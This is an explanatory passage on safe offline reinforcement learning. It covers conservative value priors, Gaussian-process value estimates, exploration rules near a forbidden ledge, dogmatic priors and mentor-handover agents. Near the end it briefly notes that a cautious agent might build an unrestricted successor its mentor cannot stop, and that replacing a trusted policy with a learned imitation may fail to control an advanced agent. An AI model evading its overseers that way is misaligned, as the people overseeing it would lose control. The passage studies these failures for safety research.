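Σ (Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′)))² + λ Σ (Q(s, a) − m)², with λ = σ²/τ²

The first sum covers the recorded transitions and the second covers all pairs.

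Theorem 1 states that, for any dataset and policy, every unsupported pair has a lower posterior mean than every supported pair if the prior mean is below one threshold and the prior variance is above another. Corollary 2 states that a large enough prior variance brings the posterior mean of every supported pair within any chosen distance ε of its true value. A greedy agent therefore picks a supported action in any state that has one. It picks the best supported action if that action's true value exceeds those of the other supported actions by more than 2ε.

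The proof widens the prior until λ approaches 0. In a group with a loop, the equations fix the values, so the prior's influence vanishes. In a group with a gap, the equations leave one degree of freedom, and even an extremely weak prior settles it. In the limit, the value of a pair d steps before the gap is a constant that depends on the rewards, plus

m × γᵈ × (Σ γʲ)/(Σ γ²ʲ)

where both sums run over the pairs in the group and j is each pair's distance from the gap. The number multiplying m is always positive. Lowering m therefore lowers every unsupported value without limit, while the supported values stay where they are.

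At the robot's discount factor of 0.9, suppose a step with no reward leads straight to a gap. A prior mean of −20 gives the step a value of −18.9 and the gap a value of −21.0. The prior has much less effect on a pair far from the gap. Suppose the robot earns 1 on each of twenty recorded steps before the data run out. The first step then has a value of 3.8 if the prior mean is −20, and the mean must be below −38 to bring it under 0. The value at the gap is then about −72, which is also the forbidden value required for a twenty-step delay in the earlier table. (These figures apply the paper's formula to the robot example.)

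The theorem shows that suitable thresholds exist, but calculating them is impractical for large problems, so Valdettaro and colleagues recommend two simpler choices. The designer can subtract the smallest recorded reward from every reward. If the data contain the smallest possible reward, every true value is then at least 0, so any negative prior mean is below all of them. The experiments use a prior mean of exactly 0. Alternatively, the designer can start from a natural baseline, such as the value of doing nothing.

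The theorem's guarantee requires a prior mean below every true value, but such a mean may not be sufficient. With a prior mean of 0, the first of the twenty rewarded steps has a value of 7.9, which is higher than the value of a supported route worth 5. This is a good choice for an agent that cares only about return, because the twenty rewards are worth 8.8 whatever follows. Valdettaro and colleagues count such reasoning as an advantage of their approach. But if the data run out at a ledge, the designer would want a much lower mean.

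### Learning about neighbouring states

Independent priors are no help with a state that the agent has never visited, and a robot moving through continuous space almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A Gaussian process solves this by making values at nearby points similar. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The designer chooses a mean and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the values of any two pairs. The common squared-exponential kernel is

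k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the pairs x and x′, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, introduced Gaussian processes for estimating values. They treated each reward as a difference between two unknown values plus noise. Every reward is then a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so ordinary Gaussian conditioning gives the posterior. Valdettaro and colleagues extend the calculation to separate transitions recorded under other policies. Their posterior mean for a pair x is

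m + cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(r − m_r)

Here r lists the rewards and m_r lists their prior means, each equal to (1 − γ)m unless the transition ends the task. K contains the prior covariances among the rewards, and c contains those between Q(x) and each reward. The paper prints m_r as the first term, apparently by mistake, but this makes no difference when m is 0, as in its Gaussian process experiments. The formula is differentiable with respect to the policy, so the program can improve the policy by gradient ascent on its average posterior value over the recorded states.

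Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this kind of inference also gives a variance, which measures how accurate each estimate is. Valdettaro and colleagues calculate the variance but choose actions by the posterior mean alone.

The 2003 model treats the noise in different equations as independent, which is correct only if transitions are deterministic. Near a ledge, this can cause a serious error. Suppose the data contain two attempts at the same step, both with a reward of 0. One leads to a safe spot with a prior mean value of 8, and the other slips onto the ledge, which has a prior mean value of −20. If both priors have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is tiny, both equations can hold only if the safe spot and the ledge have the same value. The posterior puts both at about −6, so a single slip would make the ledge look much better and the safe spot much worse.

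Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, corrected the model to handle random transitions. They split the return into its mean and a random remainder, and assumed that the remainders of different states are independent. The noise in each equation is the present state's remainder minus γ times the next state's remainder. Successive equations share a remainder, so their noise is correlated. They proved that, for a complete episode, the new model is equivalent to treating the observed returns as noisy measurements of value.

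They compared the two models on a random walk along ten states, with 400 episodes per run. Both converged to the same low error when every step went right, but only the original model converged to wrong values when some steps went left. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) uses the same approach for state-action values. But the correction assumes a continuous trajectory under the policy being evaluated, which an offline dataset may not contain. Valdettaro and colleagues keep the independent noise and restrict their theory and tests to deterministic environments. They say that a fully Bayesian treatment of stochastic environments would need a dynamics model, which they call a world model.

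### Tests on small problems

The first test used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out of a valley. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The dataset contained only four trajectories from an expert agent, and the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After training, the car reached the goal from all 15 evenly spaced starting states tested. TD3, a standard algorithm without the prior, failed when trained on the same data, and its training losses diverged.

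The posterior values were close to 1 near the goal, fell gradually along the expert's path, and stayed low elsewhere. In some unfamiliar regions, the low values reflected a lack of evidence rather than real danger, since the policy would have reached the goal from there.

The researchers chose the length scales by looking at the data, then adjusted them slightly after running the experiment. Performance was the same when they multiplied the state length scales by anything from 0.25 to 5. With a multiplier of 0.2, the agent treated nearby states as almost unrelated and reached the goal from 11 of the 15 starting states. With a multiplier of 6, it treated distant states as familiar and reached the goal from 13.

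A second test exposed a problem with the kernel's smoothness assumption. An agent moved through a simple maze using data from 400 separate transitions, one in each of four directions from 100 spots. Some steps led into an area with no further data. The agent avoided them and reached the goal, although a method that imitates the data would have no basis for treating them differently from the other steps. But near one boundary, a downward step reached the goal and earned 1, while the same step from slightly further left earned 0 and ended in the unexplored area. The kernel assumes that two such similar steps have similar values. Because the second step earned 0, the posterior fit this assumption by giving the unexplored spot a value close to 1. If that spot had been a ledge, the posterior would have overestimated the value of a dangerous place.

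The posterior variance can also be misleading. A recorded step into a gap doesn't show whether the two values it connects are high or low, but if γ is close to 1, it reduces the standard deviation of each to about 71 per cent of the prior's. An agent that used low variance as a sign of safety would be slightly too confident about such a step.

### Tests on simulated robots

The exact calculation requires the inverse of a matrix with a row for every transition, which is impractical for large datasets. Valdettaro and colleagues therefore also train a neural network to approximate the posterior mean. Its loss is

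Σ (Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′)))² + α E[(Q(s, a) − m)²]

The second term pulls values towards the prior mean, with a strength set by α. If it applies evenly to all state-action pairs in a finite environment, the values that minimise the loss are exactly the posterior means under independent priors. In practice, the program applies the pull only in recorded states, to ten actions sampled from the current policy in each state. The rest of the program is soft actor-critic, which Thomas and colleagues also built on.

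The main experiment used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. They cover three simulated robots (a running cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker), with five datasets for each robot, ranging from random to expert behaviour. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. The researchers averaged their results over five random seeds and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. The table adds averages for the worst and best data, calculated from the published scores.

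| Method | All 15 datasets | Random data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative value prior | 76.9 | 22.3 | 105.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 68.9 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| TD3 with behaviour cloning | 67.6 | 7.0 | 104.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 67.3 | 10.2 | 100.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 49.6 | 2.4 | 102.1 |
| Soft actor-critic, no prior | 9.0 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

The comparison with the last row shows how much the prior matters, since the underlying algorithm is almost the same. CQL is the most similar method because it also adds a term to the soft actor-critic loss, but it trains the agent on a lower bound for value. Two more complicated methods did about as well as the conservative prior. MCQ averaged 79.2 on the same 15 datasets, and ATAC averaged 68.4 on 12 of them, where the prior-based agent averaged 69.7.

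These scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings by running trained policies in the true environments and reported the best results. They tuned α separately for each dataset, with final values from 0.00001 to 0.1. They set the prior mean to 0 for ten datasets, because a robot that does nothing earns about 0. For four others they first subtracted the smallest reward, and for one they used a mean of −10. Such tuning is common in offline learning, but it is a problem for a safety designer, because trying several prior strengths on a real robot means running the robot with the ones that turn out to be too weak.

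The researchers also varied the prior on one of the cheetah datasets. Weakening it, by lowering α or raising the mean, generally improved the score up to a critical point, after which training became unstable. Too strong a prior lowered the score more gradually. In an example run with an α of 0.000001, the losses and values diverged, while at 0.01 training was stable but returns were lower. The researchers suggest using the smallest α that keeps training stable, which a designer can judge from the training losses without running the robot. This rule is designed to maximise return, and the training losses do not show whether a forbidden action has a low enough value.

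### What a forbidden region needs instead

None of these experiments measured safety violations, and the agent had no dynamics model. The theorem also needs a prior with a low mean and a large variance, so that data can easily raise the values they support. A prior meant to keep the agent out of a forbidden region, such as a ledge, would instead need a small variance around its low mean, so that data could not easily raise the values there.

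Suppose the dataset includes a successful crossing of the ledge that continued to the bay, with a total value of 8. The crossing is supported, so by Corollary 2 its posterior mean will be close to 8 if the prior variance is large, whatever the prior mean. The published method would then learn to cross the ledge. Tightening the prior for all pairs wouldn't solve this, because it would also stop the agent from learning about ordinary routes. The prior would also have to be extremely tight. With the mountain car's noise variance of 0.00001 and the value of the far side known, the ledge's prior would need a standard deviation below 0.009 to keep its value under 5.

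One remedy is to delete every forbidden transition from the dataset before training. The data then contain no transition out of the ledge, so any path that reaches it ends in a gap, and every state-action pair on that path becomes unsupported. If the prior meets the conditions of Theorem 1, a greedy agent that starts in a state with a supported action will choose a supported action. The next state also has one, because the current policy's path from there must end in a loop. By induction, the agent never takes a forbidden action. This argument follows from the theorem but does not appear in the paper. It requires a deterministic environment and data that contain complete paths to safety. A model-based agent would also have to discard any forbidden transitions its model generates, because they would fill the gap again.

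The other remedy is a prior that varies by region, with a low mean and small variance for forbidden pairs and a wide prior elsewhere. Valdettaro and colleagues' derivation already allows the variance to differ between pairs. If p(s, a) is the probability that the program samples a pair for the pull towards the prior mean, the implied prior variance is

τ²(s, a) = σ²/(α p(s, a))

The program must sample a forbidden pair 100 times as often as an ordinary pair to give the forbidden pair a standard deviation of 1 and the ordinary pair a standard deviation of 10. It can use a different mean for each pair in the same loss.

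The published sampling rule would work badly for this purpose. It draws actions from the current policy, so the less often the policy steps onto the ledge, the less often the program pulls that action's value down. If the probability of taking the action falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the prior's implied standard deviation becomes ten times larger. The prior is therefore weakest when the robot has learned to avoid the ledge. Valdettaro and colleagues also note that the program does not pull down values for states outside the data. A safety designer would need to sample the forbidden region separately throughout training. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach, changing the value function so that the agent heads back from unfamiliar states to familiar ones.

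### How a low value spreads

A prior that varies by region also affects pairs outside the region, because the reward equation links each pair to the next. Suppose the robot takes a step with no reward, and its policy would step onto the ledge next. The ledge has a prior mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 1, while the earlier step has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the noise is negligible, the reward equation requires the step's value to be 0.9 times the ledge's. The prior mean of the difference between them is

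0 − 0.9 × (−20) = 18

and its variance is 10² + 0.9² × 1² = 100.81. The observed difference is 0, so Gaussian conditioning moves the step's value by −18 × 100/100.81, to about −17.9. The ledge's value hardly changes, rising to −19.8. The agent has learned from a single transition, without ever visiting the ledge, that the step is almost as bad as the ledge itself.

As before, the ledge's prior must be stronger than the step's. If both priors had a standard deviation of 10, the step would end up at −9.9 and the ledge at −11.0.

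This spread depends on the policy. If the robot learns to turn back after the step, the equation links the step's value to the value of turning back instead, and the step's value can rise again. This is correct, because a spot near a ledge is dangerous only to a robot that cannot or will not turn back.

A kernel instead spreads low values by distance alone. Suppose the designer enters the ledge's value as an exact observation of −20 in a Gaussian process with a mean of 0 and a squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ. The expected value at a distance d from the ledge is then −20 × exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

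| Distance from the ledge | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Half a length scale | −17.6 |
| 1 length scale | −12.1 |
| 2 length scales | −2.7 |
| 3 length scales | −0.2 |

This gives the robot a safety margin around the ledge, but only because the designer happened to choose a suitable length scale, ℓ. If ℓ is 10 centimetres, the robot will avoid unexplored floor within about 20 centimetres of the edge, but if ℓ is 2 metres, it may avoid the whole room.

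The kernel can also spread a low value from a dangerous action to safe ones. In a navigation example, Engel and colleagues multiply a kernel on states by a kernel on directions of movement, which equals 1 for identical directions and falls steadily to a constant b for opposite ones. They recommend a positive b because even opposite moves from the same place usually have similar values, but this is not true beside a ledge. With b at 0.2, a value of −20 for stepping towards the ledge lowers the estimated value of walking alongside it to −12 and of stepping directly away to −4.

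More data close to the ledge can make the value estimates worse. Suppose the agent learns that a pair half a length scale from the ledge has a value of 5. The expected value must now rise by 25 over that half length scale, and the kernel extrapolates the slope. One length scale from the ledge, beyond the safe pair, the expected value is 23.4, although no real value can exceed 10. A greedy robot would head for that unexplored spot. A prior for a forbidden region should therefore allow a sharp edge, for example by putting the low value in the prior mean and using a kernel that gives pairs inside the region no covariance with pairs outside it. The low value would then affect other pairs only through the reward equation.

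### Does pessimism cost too much?

A conservative prior treats every unfamiliar action as bad, even though many are good. Xie, Cheng and colleagues accept that pessimism makes offline learning more robust but warn that too much can be equally damaging, because it prevents the agent from finding good policies. They propose being pessimistic only about the value of the starting state, using value functions that satisfy the Bellman equations, instead of lowering the value of each state-action pair separately.

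*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues against pessimism using a gambling machine with two arms. One arm pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that arm. The paper's conservative agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. With a large enough penalty, it never tries the other arm, even if that arm always pays out. An agent that maximises expected return over its posterior, and remembers what happens, tries the unknown arm and then settles on the better one, so it risks a small loss for a possible large gain.

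The same paper tested an agent of this kind, NEUBAY, which learns from the imagined rollouts of 100 dynamics models. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On the 12 D4RL datasets that both papers used, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and the conservative value prior averaged 69.7. On the random data, NEUBAY averaged 31.9 and the conservative value prior 22.3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism because the agents differ in other ways, including NEUBAY's use of both a dynamics model and a memory.

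A better test adds pessimism to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. Subtracting small uncertainty penalties from the imagined rewards left the average on those 12 datasets almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4. The two largest penalties reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, but a suitable penalty raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. The best amount of pessimism varies from task to task, and the researchers say designers can restore the penalties where safety is critical.

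Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the objection to agents that keep learning after deployment. If offline training wrongly gives an action almost no probability, the agent may never try it, and so never correct the mistake through later experience. They argue that offline training should instead preserve the agent's ability to remember, explore and correct itself. They concede that some conservatism may be necessary, and that in high-stakes settings it fits naturally with safety requirements.

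An agent's degree of pessimism can be adjusted after training. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent to estimate a lower bound on value for each of many confidence levels. After deployment, the agent can change the level if its observations suggest that it has been too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Valdettaro and colleagues regard their method as a milder form of pessimism. Many conservative methods maximise a lower bound on value, which protects against the worst case the data allow. Their method maximises expected value, the standard criterion in Bayesian decision theory, and all its caution comes from the prior. They argue that worst-case methods can greatly reduce average performance. They cite *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, in which Xu and Mannor say that planning for the worst case can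 give mediocre results in every case.

But Xu and Mannor's experiment also shows that expected value does not account for the risk of large costs. They planned the maintenance of a machine whose running costs were uncertain, and calculated a range of policies from the best on average to the best in the worst case. They simulated each policy 300 times. Policies close to the best on average had the lowest mean cost, but did worse on measures that penalised large costs more heavily. Xu and Mannor conclude that risk-averse people benefit from some robustness, even when the expected costs are exactly right.

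The robot faced the same choice at the corner next to the ledge. It cut the corner because it averaged its networks' predictions, and it would not have done so if it had planned for the worst one. An expected-value agent can be just as cautious there only if the designer lowers the forbidden value from −20 to below about −41.

The evidence against pessimism mostly concerns actions about which nobody knows anything. The reason for exploring an unknown arm does not apply to a ledge that a designer has marked, because the designer already knows something about it. A bad choice in the gambling problem loses one payout out of a hundred plays, while a robot that tests the ledge may not get a second try. Limiting the low prior to the marked region would also avoid most of the disadvantages of pessimism, because the robot could still treat unfamiliar, unmarked actions as potentially good.

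## Exploration, and dangers the designer did not mark

An agent that learns by acting must sometimes try an action whose value it doesn't know, or it could miss a better one. Its exploration rule can send it into the forbidden region even if no observation has weakened the prior that assigns low value to that region.

### Three rules and one belief

Until now, the robot has always taken the action with the highest expected value. Exploring agents often use one of two other rules, which van der Vaart and colleagues describe. An optimistic agent calculates an upper confidence bound on each action's value and takes the action with the highest bound. An agent that uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one set of values at random from its posterior and acts greedily on that draw for one action or one episode. Its chance of picking an action is therefore about equal to the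 probability it assigns to that action being the best.

Suppose the robot knows that the long route is worth exactly 5 and gives the ledge's value a Gaussian prior with mean −20. The table compares the three rules for a tight prior and a wide one.

| Rule | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Scores the ledge at −20 and avoids it | Scores the ledge at −20 and avoids it |
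| Posterior sampling | Takes the ledge in 3 of 10¹³⁸ choices | Takes the ledge in 0.6% of choices |
| Upper bound of three standard deviations | Scores the ledge at −17 and avoids it | Scores the ledge at 10 and takes it |

The prior mean is the same throughout, so with the wide prior, whether the robot falls depends only on the rule it follows. The optimistic robot falls on its first trip and breaks. If it could still record the resulting −20, with a noise level of 2, its upper bound for the ledge would drop to −14 and it would never go back. The sampling robot has a 46 per cent chance of stepping onto the ledge at least once in a hundred trips. The exploration bonus of Dearden and colleagues is only 0.02 here, so a robot that used it would stay off the ledge.

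For the optimistic robot, the prior mean plus three standard deviations must be below 5, so the standard deviation must be below 8.3. A robot that samples needs a tighter prior if it makes many choices. The standard deviation must be below about 5.3 to keep the chance of taking the ledge below one in a million per choice, and below 4.2 to keep it below one in a billion. The designer can also lower the mean. With a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 10, the optimistic robot's upper bound is −20, and the sampling robot takes the ledge about twice in 100 million choices.

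The sampling risk also depends on the other available actions. If the robot's estimate of the long route's value has a standard deviation of 5, the chance of taking the ledge doubles to 1.3 per cent, because a low draw for the long route can now coincide with a high one for the ledge. If a state has twenty forbidden actions with independent wide priors, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one of them draws a higher value than a route worth exactly 5.

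The same problem arises when the designer builds the danger into the dynamics model. Beta(99, 1) and Beta(0.99, 0.01) priors on the chance of falling both give the ledge an expected value of −19.7. An agent that samples models takes the ledge whenever it draws a chance of falling below 3 in 28. This practically never happens under the first prior, but it happens in about 0.12 per cent of choices under the second.

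Both exploration rules also depend on the shape of the posterior, which a poor likelihood can distort. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that a sampling agent then no longer picks actions in proportion to their chance of being best, and that an optimistic agent uses incorrect bounds. They consider overly tight bounds potentially more catastrophic than loose ones, since the agent might never take the best action. For a forbidden pair, a loose bound is the worse error because it leads to an accident. Lowering the posterior's temperature cannot change the ledge's expected value, but it helps a sampling robot. At a temperature of 0.1, the wide prior's standard deviation shrinks to 3.2 and the chance of taking the ledge falls to about 1 in 10¹⁵.

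### Why a low prior protects itself

A robot that stays off the ledge never collects the real data that could raise its estimate of the ledge's value. A prior that keeps the robot away therefore persists unless simulated crossings override it.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how far this effect can go for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally under a prior covering every computable environment. Its rewards and scaled values lie between 0 and 1. They chose an arbitrary computable policy π and added to the prior an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

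The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. As long as the agent follows π, both predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. After rescaling, the new environment always has probability 1/(1 + ε). The value of departing from π is therefore at most

ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. The agent follows π for as long as it expects to earn more than ε by doing so. If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91 per cent sure that any departure is disastrous, and it cannot leave π while it expects more than a tenth of the maximum reward.

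Leike and Hutter present this as a defect. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes, so a bad prior can bias it indefinitely. The designer of a forbidden region wants that bias to last. The robot's prior is even harder to escape, because AIXI may depart from π when it expects very little future value, whereas the robot's ordinary actions can never be worth less than 0, let alone −20.

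But if the designer has wrongly marked the sturdy ramp as dangerous, a greedy robot never tries it and so never discovers the mistake. A robot that uses posterior sampling with a standard deviation of 10 first tries the ramp after about 161 trips on average, having lost 3 on each, or about 480 in total. It also first tries the ledge after about 161 trips, because the designer gave both the same prior. Whatever the standard deviation, the robot can't discover the mistake about the ramp without being exposed to the ledge at the same rate.

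*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyses how much a poor prior can worsen the performance of an agent that samples. It studies a special case of the bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. If the prior gives the true model a small probability p, the worst-case regret after T choices grows in proportion to √(T/p). Cutting p from 1 per cent to one in a million therefore makes the worst case 100 times as bad. Under this formula, the agent could be wrong on nearly every choice once p is well below 1/T.

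*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how an agent that models itself as part of its environment can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards. The paper notes that extra exploration can correct dogmatic beliefs, but that such exploration is often unsafe because it is random, and could disable the agent.

An agent can also get help from someone who already knows the environment's dangers. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) adds a subroutine to posterior sampling that decides when to delegate an action to an external advisor. The resulting algorithm has bounded regret even when the environment contains traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo, and is not restarted between attempts. The proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

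*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to infinitely many states. Its agent asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns to similar states. Under standard assumptions, both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time, so it needs help on a shrinking share of its steps. A mentor who drives over the ramp could supply the real evidence that the robot's prior prevents it from collecting.

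### How informative a prior must be

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* measured how different priors affect accidents during exploration. Its priors are over the dynamics instead of value, but the designer must still choose how pessimistic and how confident to make them. The agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, and it has a Dirichlet prior over where each action leads.

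Before each step, the agent estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can after the first one. It then adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

Φ = expected risk + √(V × C/(1 − C))

Here V is the variance of the agent's belief about the risk and C is the confidence it requires. By Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least C confident that the true risk is no higher than Φ, apart from errors in approximating V and the expected risk. The agent prefers high-valued actions among those whose Φ is within a fixed limit. If no action is within the limit, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk. C falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state, so the margin between Φ and the expected risk gradually disappears.

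In the main task, the agent crosses a narrow bridge on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where each move goes in the intended direction 96 per cent of the time. The uninformative prior has one count for every outcome. The weak prior has 12 counts for the intended outcome and one for each other outcome, and the strong prior has 96 and one. When the agent has five actions, the chance of slipping in any particular direction is 20 per cent under the uninformative prior, 6.25 per cent under the weak prior and 1 per cent, the correct figure, under the strong prior.

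The margin can be large. Consider a single step away from one unsafe neighbour, with C at 0.9. Φ is then 24 per cent under the weak prior and 4 per cent under the strong one. As C approaches 0, these figures fall to 6.25 and 1 per cent. (These figures follow from the paper's formula but do not appear in it.)

The table shows the average number of unsafe entries and successful crossings over ten agents. The version with nine actions also allows diagonal moves.

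| Prior and risk limit | Episodes | Unsafe entries, 5 actions | Crossings, 5 actions | Unsafe entries, 9 actions | Crossings, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 | 173.4 | 299.1 |
| Uninformative, 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 | 523.2 | 348.9 |
| Weak, 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 | 38.9 | 444.7 |
| Weak, 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Strong, 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 | 15.4 | 391.7 |
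| Strong, 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 | 2.2 | 430.0 |
| Q-learning | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 | 1,119.2 | 367.9 |

At the 1 per cent limit with five actions, the weak prior was much safer than the correct one, because the agent with the correct prior accepted the risk of walking beside an unsafe cell. Tightening the limit to 0.33 per cent nearly removed this difference in safety and increased the number of crossings. In this version of the task, exaggerating a danger and tolerating less of it therefore had similar effects on safety.

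The exaggeration was less reliable when the task changed. With nine actions, the weak prior's 12 counts are weighed against eight other outcomes instead of four, so the predicted chance of moving as intended falls from 75 to 60 per cent. Crossings fell sharply to 17.6. The strong prior still gives the intended move a 92 per cent chance, and its results barely changed.

The uninformative prior performed worst under the strict limit. With five actions, it led to about 139 unsafe entries per 500 episodes, against 54 under the loose limit. When the agent first sees an unsafe cell, it judges every action too risky and picks one at random. If it stays put and nothing happens, the predicted chance of a slip in any particular direction when staying drops from 1 in 5 to 1 in 6. Staying now looks safest, so the agent repeats it on every visit. In one run, it kept choosing to stay in the same cell until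 it slipped out. A single lucky observation, with no warning from the designer, had led it to stop trying other actions there.

A second task used the arcade game Pacman. The agent had to eat two pieces of food in a maze while a ghost chased it. It started with the uninformative prior and a risk limit of 33 per cent. The ghost caught it 77 times in 311 episodes when it looked two steps ahead, and 68 times in 275 episodes when it looked three steps ahead. Training stopped once the success rate passed 75 per cent, so the failure rate is about 25 per cent in both cases and only the speed of learning differs. Each figure comes from a single agent. According to the paper, looking further ahead raises every risk estimate, so a lower risk limit might have had the same effect. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes.

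The results list the Q-learning baseline as having a penalty, but unsafe states have a reward of 0 in the description of the bridge, so the comparison is weak evidence about penalties.

### Making the agent wary of anything new

In those tests, the agent could recognise every nearby danger. A designer can prepare the agent for unmarked dangers by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. Suppose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments that give a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent never receives −L, so −L affects its behaviour only through its predictions. Values are scaled so that receiving a reward of 1 forever has value 1.

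An agent with this prior becomes more cautious as it earns more reward. If its usual behaviour reliably earns 0.9 per step, a new scheme can add at most 0.1 but might earn −L per step forever. If L is 1,000, the scheme is worth trying only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1/1,001, or about 1 in 10,000. An agent that earns only 0.1 per step would accept a chance of disaster nine times as high.

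Caution alone does not help in a situation where every action looks dangerous. The agent therefore hands control to a mentor, a policy that the designer trusts, whenever the highest value it can predict falls to −1 or below. If p is the predicted chance that all future rewards will be −L, this value is at most

1 − (L + 1)p

With an L of 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance is enough to trigger the handover. Mentors also sometimes take over to show the agent what they can achieve.

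The first theorem about this design concerns performance. It assumes that the prior gives the true environment some positive probability w and that real rewards are never negative. The agent's regret compared with the best mentor then grows more slowly than time, and the expected number of exploratory steps under a mentor's control in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. The expected number of steps on which the safety rule triggers a handover is at most

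L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

This number is finite because the pessimistic environments have limited weight and lose some of it each time a negative reward they predict does not occur. But the limit can still be large, at about 138,000 steps for an L of 1,000, the robot's discount factor of 0.9 and a w of one in a million.

The safety theorem requires a prior over all computable environments, in which each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. For any event E that a program can recognise, such as the robot leaving the floor, this prior includes an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives a reward of −L forever once E happens. Until E happens, no observation counts against this environment. This works like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that the disaster follows a new kind of event instead of a departure from one policy.

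If the shortest program that recognises E is K bits long, this environment keeps a share of the posterior of at least roughly 2^(−K). The theorem says that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a constant C that is the same for every event, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. The designer doesn't have to know what E is. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required, however, and with it the limit on safety handovers. Even without the constant, a 20-bit event needs an L of about a million.

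The constant depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can ruin AIXI's behaviour. The ideal agent also cannot be computed, so a real program could only approximate it. Its trade-off between safety and performance still has to be tested experimentally.

The theorem also makes safety depend on the mentors. It does not protect against a disaster that a mentor causes, and a mentor may have to take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent also cannot distinguish a new disaster from a new success. If a simple program can recognise an achievement beyond the mentors' ability, a large enough L prevents the agent from reaching it. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

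Replacing the mentor with a learned imitation may be unsafe. Many agents are penalised for departing from a trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) shows that when a Bayesian model trained to predict the trusted policy replaces that policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

### Inferring the danger from demonstrations

People often avoid dangers they would find hard to list. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses safe demonstrations to assign lower values to behaviour that people did not show. Its method, SafeQIL, has no dynamics model or explicit prior, but it addresses the designer's problem of working out which values to lower.

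SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent learns from both the ordinary task reward and a safety reward of ln φ, which is never positive. As φ falls, weight shifts from the task reward to the safety reward. At a φ of 0.5 the safety reward is −0.7, and at 0.01 it is −4.6. With the robot's discount factor, staying forever in states with a φ of 0.01 would be worth −46 if only the safety reward counted.

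The loss function also caps the values of unfamiliar states. For each one, the program finds a similar demonstrated state and calculates a value target b from the demonstrator's action there. It then adds the penalty

(max(Q, b) − b)²

which is zero if Q is already below b. Suppose the robot estimates a value of 8 beside the ledge, and the closest demonstrated state lies on the long route, with a value of 5. The penalty pulls the estimate down towards 5 but no further. The cap therefore removes an attractive overestimate, while any strongly negative value has to come from the safety reward. (The paper's formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this is presumably a misprint.)

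By the paper's theorem, the value of an unsupported pair is at most the lowest value among the closest demonstrated pairs that the agent can reach afterwards. The agent earns no positive reward until it returns to familiar states, and the proof assumes that it cannot then do better than the demonstrator. The theorem requires a yes-or-no judgement of whether a state is safe. SafeQIL uses probabilities instead, so the bound can fail, which is why the program adds it as a penalty.

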